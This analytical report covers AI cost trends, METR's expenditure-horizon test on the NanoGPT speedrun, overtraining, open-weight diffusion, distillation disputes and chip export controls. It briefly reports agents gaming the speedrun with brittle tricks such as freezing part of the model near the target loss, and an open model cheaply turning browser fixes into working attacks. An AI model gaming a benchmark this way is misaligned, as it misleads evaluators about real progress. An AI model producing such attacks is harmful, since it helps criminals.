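Matching earlier results became much cheaper, even as the best results became more expensive. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.65 per puzzle, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. A year earlier, o3 had cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 390 times as much, for a lower score. The ratio would be about 290 with ARC Prize's original price for o3 and about 2,900 with the price ARC Prize used in March 2025.

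This fall came from using fewer billed tokens, not from cheaper ones. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens, about twice the price ARC Prize now uses for o3. At $168 per million, $11.65 buys at most about 69,000 output tokens, several hundred times fewer than the 57 million that o3 used. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the Pro version works, so each billed token may involve more computation than an ordinary one.

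GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much per puzzle as a person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% at $1.47 per puzzle, less than a third of what a person cost.

Broader estimates all show the price of a given level of performance falling every year, but at different rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined historical prices with test results for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50.

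Ruiloba Portilla also made a new estimate from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The calculation multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens a model uses, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. For each of several scores, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that reached it and fitted a line to the cost over time. The median decline was 73-fold per year.

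A weighted average of the same lines gave an absurd 32,000 times a year. The weights favoured lines with small statistical errors, and the line for scores of 20 or more dominated the average. That line began with o1, which used many very expensive tokens, so it then fell extremely steeply. Without it, the weighted average was 27 times a year. The median of 73 is much less sensitive to a single extreme line, but the gap between 27 and 73 is a fair indication of how uncertain these rates are.

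| Source of estimate | Fall in cost per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 3 years |
| Epoch AI, median | 50 times | 14 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73 times | 13 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted average without the outlier | 27 times | 17 months |

For a multi-year forecast, the lower rates are probably safer. Estimates that start from the first reasoning models include a rapid correction of unusually high prices, which companies can't repeat every year.

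A falling price also doesn't mean a company can run proportionally more copies on the chips it already has. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the decline to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Competition may cut a company's profit on each token without changing the computation needed to produce it, and better hardware helps only once the company has bought it. The cluster that started with 10,000 copies would therefore take longer to get back to one million than the table suggests, unless its owner added chips.

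### How both trends can hold

A simple cost curve reconciles the two trends. Suppose that each level of ability costs ten times as much per task as the level below it, that better methods cut the cost of every existing level to a tenth each year, and that the best available model gains two levels a year. The table shows the cost per task, with each year's best model in bold.

| Level of ability | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
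|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **$10** | $1 | $0.10 |
| 3 | Not available | **$100** | $10 |
| 5 | Not available | Not available | **$1,000** |

Each year, a customer satisfied with level 1 pays a tenth of what they paid the year before, but one who always wants the best model pays ten times as much. If the best model gained only one level a year, its cost would stay at $10. The cost of the best models rises when developers reach higher levels faster than better methods reduce the cost of each level.

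A customer who can spend $100 per task can use the best model in year 1 but falls behind in year 2, when $100 buys level 4 and the best model is at level 5. Ord was worried about this gap between what a model can do and what most people can afford to have it do.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long human-level systems might cost more than people. If the first such system cost ten times a human wage, it would reach parity in about six months at Ruiloba Portilla's rate, or in 12 to 17 months at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found. If it cost 100 times the wage, parity would take twice as long. Scenarios in which the economy changes within weeks of a breakthrough therefore depend on the first systems being cheap, while the initial price matters little in scenarios that cover a decade.

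### When people are better value than agents

These comparisons assume that an agent and a person finish the same task. Open-ended work, such as making a program faster, is never finished, so the relevant comparison is how much improvement each additional dollar buys. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

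METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six improvements, which had taken them about 140 hours and saved 9.8% in total. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every improvement, then raised those estimates to match the interviews. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

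METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the record from March 2026. The budget covered the models' tokens and experiments on 32 H100s. Because training times vary at random, METR re-ran each claimed improvement many times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record most, by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%.

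These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because contributors also drew on published research and casual discussions that it couldn't count. That would make the true horizons longer. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target loss. The maintainer described most of the agents' changes as fiddling with settings.

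The shape of the curve matters more than the exact horizon for the copies premise. Even if an agent does better than a person on the first $1,000, running a second copy may not double the gain. METR compares the agents to pickers who can reach only the low apples. Once the first copy has picked those, a second finds little left, while a person can still reach higher. A scenario that counts a million copies as a million researchers assumes that the copies won't run out of ideas they can find.

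Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, so even free tokens would have lowered the total by only 10% to 30%. METR blames some of the experiment costs on its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to many chips and led them to run wasteful experiments. It doubts that a more efficient set-up would greatly change the horizons or the largest speed-up the agents found.

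The contest uses a tiny model, and METR tested only agents working alone. A person working with an agent may do better than either would alone. Companies have also released stronger models since July. METR expects agents to eventually keep their advantage over people at every budget, at which point there will be no expenditure horizon. By many definitions, AI research would be automated once agents had that advantage in all the main kinds of research work.

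### Smaller models trained for longer

Developers can reduce the cost of long reasoning by making each token cheaper. A model half the size needs about half as much compute per token, but it normally performs worse. Training it on more text can make up some of the difference.

Under the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, the most efficient ratio for training is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers call training on more text than that "overtraining". It uses some extra compute during training but saves compute on every answer afterwards.

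Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how far developers should take this if they plan to sample many answers to each question. They extended the Chinchilla formula for loss with a term for the number of attempts, k:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, k is the number of attempts, and the remaining letters are constants estimated from experiments. The loss here measures how far the model is from getting at least one attempt right. The developer has a training budget of 6 × N × D FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × N × k FLOP per token of answer. With both budgets fixed, a smaller N allows more training tokens and more attempts.

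An inference budget of 140 billion FLOP covers one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or 70 attempts by a model with one billion. If the large model solves a problem on 30% of attempts and the small one on 2%, the small model has about a 76% chance of finding the answer at least once in 70 attempts.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models on eight simple tasks and tried a second method that predicts accuracy directly. By both methods, the optimal models were much smaller and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers then built heavily overtrained models, which outperformed models built by the Chinchilla rule at the same training and inference budgets. The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning, although overtrained models were harder to fine-tune.

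All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to commercial models means extrapolating very far. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise a correct attempt, and it covers repeated short answers, whereas reasoning models mostly write long chains of thought.

Developers have nevertheless moved in the recommended direction, toward smaller models trained on more data. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the size of new models relative to the Chinchilla rule has halved about every 15 months. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 400 tokens per active parameter. A conventional model trained by the rule with the same compute would have about 166 billion parameters, compared with the base model's 37 billion active ones, and generating each token would cost about 4.5 times as much.

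Advanced models can't keep getting smaller indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla cites research suggesting that below a certain size, a model fails to learn rare and complex tasks no matter how much data it is trained on, because common tasks take up its limited capacity. Those rare tasks may be the reason a scenario needs an advanced model.

### Prices, access and the division of compute

Companies used to offer most customers much the same model, but now they sell different amounts of reasoning. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, developers could choose among five levels of reasoning, from none to extra high. The standard version cost $14 per million output tokens and the Pro version cost $168, twelve times as much.

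The most expensive option often adds little. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the standard version at its highest setting scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, while Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72, about eight times the price. Ord expects price tiers like these to make access to advanced AI less equal, because people with more money can now get better answers from the same model.

Longer answers also increase the share of a model's lifetime compute that goes to inference. In Ord's example of a GPT-4-class model, deployment would use more compute than pretraining after 10 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, or after 100 million answers of 100,000 tokens each.

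Companies publish too little to show how they divide their chips between training and inference, but the trade-off between the two gives a rough idea of which division uses the least compute. For small changes, Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of this trade-off implies that a company that cuts training compute by 1% has to increase inference compute by 1% to 2% to keep the same performance. Total compute is lowest when the amount saved on training equals the amount added to inference, which happens when training uses between one and two times as much compute as inference. Inference would then account for a third to a half of the compute used on the model over its lifetime.

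If customers ask for so much thinking that inference goes well above that share, the company can save money by training the next model more heavily so that it needs fewer tokens or fewer parameters. Overtraining does this, and so does the additional RL that let o3 match o1 with about a third of the tokens. Putting more compute back into training lowers the cost of running each copy and partly restores the conditions that older scenarios assumed.

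## How fast reasoning abilities spread to other developers

According to the entry-cost premise, the price of the next training run determines how far followers trail leaders. A company that can't afford the run has to wait until the same result becomes cheaper. Reasoning models test this premise because other developers reproduced them within months, some for very little money.

### Access for followers, advances for leaders

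Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. They write a model's performance, p, as a function of the money spent on training compute, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so a dollar buys more performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

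Cheaper training gives more developers access to a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. It also lets all developers, including the leaders, train better models on the same budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. By the time a mid-sized company can afford to train a model as good as last year's best, the largest investors have usually built a better one. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) described the same two effects for training data.

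By this argument, a follower that spends 1/r as much as the leader trails by roughly ln r ÷ ln g years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 20 months behind.

Pilz and colleagues expected leading developers to lengthen this wait by raising their budgets and keeping their algorithms secret. The wait would shrink where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for recognising handwritten digits, or where a leading developer releases its model's weights. They thought developers would stay in control of models that they host and let customers query through an interface (API), but customers can also use the answers to train a competing model.

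Recent models have caught up much faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 150 for GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as it did from 2020 to 2025, catching up with an eleventh of the compute should have taken more than two years. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is three times too high, the predicted wait is still over a year. Followers must have had some help besides general gains in algorithmic efficiency.

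### What DeepSeek spent on R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1-preview and 46 days after OpenAI released the full o1. R1 matched the full o1's AIME score, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts R1's cost at about a thirtieth of o1's, although this partly reflects how much each company chose to charge. Anyone could download R1's weights and build products with them.

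DeepSeek later reported that the reinforcement learning and other post-training for R1 had taken about 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000. This excludes the base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at the same rate. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or smaller experiments. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth roughly $1 billion.

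The cost of following o1 therefore depended on whether a company already had a strong base model. A company without one needed millions of dollars for the final training run alone, plus the staff and chips to prepare for it. A company with a model as good as V3 could add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars if it knew the method, and DeepSeek had published both the model and the method. These figures fit Amodei's account of a brief "crossover point".

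DeepSeek also released six smaller reasoning models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, without any RL. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size with RL for more than 10,000 steps, that model scored 47%. For a small model, imitating R1's reasoning worked much better than RL and took far less compute.

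### Why reasoning traces are good training data

A reasoning trace is a written-out chain of thought. A model that imitates one has a target for every token, whereas a model trained with RL may get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Developers can also keep only traces that end in a correct answer, so the model can learn from solutions to problems it would never have solved itself.

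The student model may already have much of the ability it needs. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that reasoning is latent in pretrained models, because very few examples are enough to bring it out. The evidence comes from *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions, each paired with a reasoning trace. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality.

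The researchers also controlled how long the model reasoned, either by cutting its reasoning short or by adding the word "Wait" when it would have stopped. With this method, the model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27% in relative terms, scoring 57% on the 2024 AIME against about 45%. Extending the reasoning accounted for 7 of the 57 points. The full o1 and R1 scored nearly 80%, so the experiment cheaply reproduced the performance of o1-preview but not that of the best reasoning models of the time.

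The s1 model was cheap because other companies had already paid for the expensive parts. Alibaba had trained the base model, and the reasoning traces came from Google's Gemini. A later version, s1.1, used traces from R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

Buying traces costs little compared with pretraining. If each trace has 10,000 tokens, a set of 1,000 costs about $22 at R1's launch price and $600 at o1's. A set of 800,000 costs about $17,500 at R1's price and $480,000 at o1's. Even $480,000 is less than a tenth of the cost of V3's final training run.

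OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the model's reasoning without training that reasoning to be suitable for users to see.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces makes it harder to copy, but developers can also train on its final answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Once DeepSeek released R1 with its reasoning visible, developers had a free source of traces and less need for OpenAI's outputs.

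### Weights without chips

Ord expected heavy inference to work against this spread, by making weights less valuable to people without chips.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 partly supports him. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) recounts that Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it lacked computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights by 27 July so that organisations with more chips could run the model. The chip shortage reduced what Moonshot could earn from K3, but also gave it a reason to share the model. American companies benefit from this kind of sharing too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers are building products on Chinese open models.

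Few individuals could run such a model themselves, so most would have to pay a company to host it. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about 19 chips with 80 gigabytes each. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price as $10 per million output tokens, half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Strong abilities reach home computers later, through smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

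Ord made an exception for people who need only a few valuable results, and an October 2026 experiment shows why. Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. That is a low price for a criminal who needs only one working attack, though it would be high for an everyday question. The Decoder adds that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models because nobody controls access to them.

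### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its ECI for general ability and a separate index for cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own cybersecurity tests, which it describes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

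| Measurement | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, at release | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days |
| Raschka, at release | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka, at release | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, at release | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, average on the ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
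| Epoch AI, average on the ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the variation comes from when researchers measure the lag. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared since. Epoch AI's ECI averages include these waits between releases, while a lag measured at release doesn't.

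The choice of tests matters even more. By Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B matched a level that closed models had reached 71 days earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis used different tests and found that the same Llama model had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. In its comparison, open models didn't match GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

Open models also lag further behind on private tests, which their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively for public tests, which would make its own estimate of the lag too low.

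Epoch AI's four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. The six-month figure is probably closer to what most people mean by a lag, because the average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year.

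It's less clear whether open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Raschka's three months and Epoch AI's six to seven suggest that they are, but the two measurements cover different models. Epoch AI made its estimate with GLM-5.3, before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the previous December, and its cybersecurity abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI still judged it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

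All these estimates compare open models with closed models that companies have released or let others test. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind the best model inside a lab is therefore longer, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

### Whether the lag has shrunk

The lag probably shrank up to January 2025. In SemiAnalysis's tests, open models took about seven months to match GPT-4o, and R1 then took about four months to follow o1-preview. Since then, the lag has shown no steady trend. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag rose from three months to four, a small change given how uncertain the scores are. AISI's estimates of the lag in cybersecurity fell. According to Ivanov, the best open-weight score on the ECI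 has risen by 13.3 points a year in the reasoning era; he cites 16.6 for the frontier as a whole. If the frontier is instead rising by 14 points a year, the estimate used above, the two are rising at almost the same pace.

Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword had measured the gap in a similar way and expected it to close. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that a frontier-level open model would appear on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

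The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. When time horizons doubled every 210 days, a model 93 days behind could complete tasks about 74% as long as the leader's. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, that falls to about 56%. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Pilz and colleagues' performance effect also predicts this.

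Followers have kept the lag this short partly by improving models they already had. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, and it was closer to the frontier at its release than K3 had been. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The gap no longer depends only on who can pay for the next pretraining run. However, both companies needed a strong base model, and post-training an older one may not be enough to keep up as the leaders' base models improve.

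### The dispute over distillation

American officials have another explanation for the short lag. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, partly through resellers that hid where the requests came from, and that some also tried to extract chains of thought. They call this distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and they consider DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

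The alleged quantity is plausible for post-training. At 10,000 tokens each, 800,000 traces contain 8 billion tokens. But DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from American models could not have replaced that pretraining run.

The agencies' timeline doesn't fit R1 well. They list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most came out after R1's first release, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025 and may have used the data for those, but it couldn't have used models released later to catch up with o1 in January. R1-Zero had also learned to reason without any reasoning examples, although its base model was trained on some text written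 by OpenAI's models.

The accusation against Moonshot fits the dates better. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which it unveiled in July, on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. A few weeks is too short for a large pretraining run but long enough for fine-tuning. If Moonshot did this, K3 still didn't match Fable 5, since K3's 95-day lag puts it level with a closed model from the spring.

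American officials raised the issue of distillation with Chinese regulators in July 2026, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. One US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

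Nobody has published an experiment that would settle this, such as a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without the American data. DeepSeek's small models distilled from R1 show that distillation can greatly improve a weak student model. It probably helps less when the student is nearly as good as its teacher. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the companies they copy.

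### Which chips matter for export controls

American export controls at first focused on chips for training large models, which requires very fast arithmetic. Reasoning models made memory speed more important. A chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can generate its reasoning.

The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the controls, shows the difference. It performs about 148 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, but it reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. For a model with 40 gigabytes of active parameters, the H20 could generate up to 100 tokens a second for a single user, and the H100 about 84. In pretraining, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic speed is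 the limit and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. Serving many users at once falls between these cases. RL also benefits from fast memory, because much of the work is generating attempts.

In his response to R1, Amodei argued that the United States should ban exports of the H20. The US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them. Supporters of sales argued that a ban would push Chinese customers towards Huawei, while opponents argued that the chips would help China run and improve reasoning models.

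Huawei has not closed the gap in computing power. Its site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

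Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which suits inference because users only send and receive text. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report naming the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

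Such a rule can limit how many users a Chinese company serves and how much RL it can run. It has less effect on distillation, because a company can pay an American developer for an answer once and train on it many times, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. Moonshot ran out of capacity within three days of unveiling K3, yet by November it had a model about two months behind the best closed ones. So far, the chip shortage seems to have limited how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than it has limited the quality of those models.

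## Who saw the shift coming, and how scenarios were revised

Few scenarios written before September 2024 gave longer thinking an important role, but the idea wasn't new. Davidson had included a version of it in his takeoff model, and Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated how much training it could replace. Four other works came close to predicting some part of the shift.

### What was in print before o1

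By 2021 researchers had already measured how training trades off against computation at the time of use, though only for a board game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. As in AlphaGo Zero, each network guided a search through possible moves. Every network trained with a search of 64 positions, and Jones then tested the finished networks with searches of 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, a player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

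Jones had expected thinking during a game to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might encounter. Jones made no forecast about language models, but the rate is close to the factor of 14 that Ruiloba Portilla's token counts gave for science questions five years later. Jones credits Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, with the idea for this experiment.

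Daniel Kokotajlo came closest on timing. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In the story's 2024, the largest training run is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and companies spend their money on fine-tuning and distillation instead of training substantially bigger models. By 2025, "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and developers make models run longer before they answer. The models work in "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for systems in which several calls to a model exchange text. Developers train whole bureaucracies with RL, and in 2026 this produces AI assistants that do useful work. The last two years of the story therefore depend on the shift, although Kokotajlo never estimated how much ability it would add.

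Kokotajlo was wrong about what the models would practise on. In his story, they learn to act by playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and later many other games. Developers instead built RL environments out of mathematics, coding and web research problems, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He hadn't considered that a video game produces a huge number of visual tokens, which are expensive to process, or that playing games would bring in little revenue. He had worked out what developers could do next with the technology they had, and he thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

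Some of his other dates were wrong. Companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and the chip shortage he expected to ease that year got worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that in late 2022 AI beat people at Diplomacy, which he had predicted for 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China, which he had predicted for mid-2024.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) gave the best early estimate of the size of the gains. It reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training and introduced the compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Ho and Berg later used for reasoning models. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters that used a trained checker to choose among 100 solutions beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered directly. The larger model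 had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute, relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
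| Imitating a larger model's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | No increase |

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Ho and Berg's central estimate for reasoning, a factor of 10, is ordinary by this standard. In one technique, which resembled R1's training, a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the model learned from the correct ones before repeating the process.

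Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap improvements of this kind would continue, but gave no dates. They rightly had low confidence in the individual estimates, since one of their simpler calculations gave an implausible gain of 1.2 million on a set of mathematics problems. They also didn't know how large the gain would be if the techniques were combined.

Their policy advice is still sound. They warned that many more people could afford to extend a frontier model's abilities than to train one, and suggested a "safety buffer", with protections that start below the level of ability known to be dangerous. They also anticipated Ord's point that high running costs hardly deter someone who needs a result only once.

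Three months before o1, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) used both Jones's exchange rate and Davidson and colleagues' survey of improvements. He described a "test-time compute overhang", meaning that models could in principle gain a lot from thinking for longer but weren't yet able to do so. He compared each token to a word of inner monologue, at about 100 words a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use coherently amounted to a few minutes of thought, while millions would amount to several months. R1's average of 8,793 thinking tokens per competition problem comes to about an hour and a half at the same rate.

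Aschenbrenner also guessed the mechanism. He wrote that perhaps "a small amount of RL" would teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search for solutions. This would require a new kind of training, because the web contains very few records of someone's complete reasoning over weeks of work. If language models followed Jones's rate, four more orders of magnitude of inference compute would improve performance about as much as three more of pretraining compute, which is roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

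He was less accurate about who would benefit. He expected open-source developers to have a much harder time competing because companies were starting to keep their methods secret, but seven months later DeepSeek published both a method and a model.

| Work | Mechanism | Date | Size | Does its story depend on the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2021 | Search during play replaces training | None | 15 times the search for 10 times the training, in Hex | It has no story |
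| *What 2026 looks like*, 2021 | Longer runs by systems trained with RL, through games | 2025 | None | Yes, from 2025 onwards |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | Many cheap improvements after training | None | Usually more than 5 times the training compute for each | It has no story |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | RL teaches a model to use long chains of thought | By the end of 2027 | Three orders of magnitude of pretraining | Partly |

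### Failing to imagine and failing to give weight

A forecaster can miss a technique by never thinking of it, or by knowing about it but giving it too little weight in the forecast. Reading more widely helps with the first problem. The second requires working out what would happen if a technique that seems minor turned out to be the main one.

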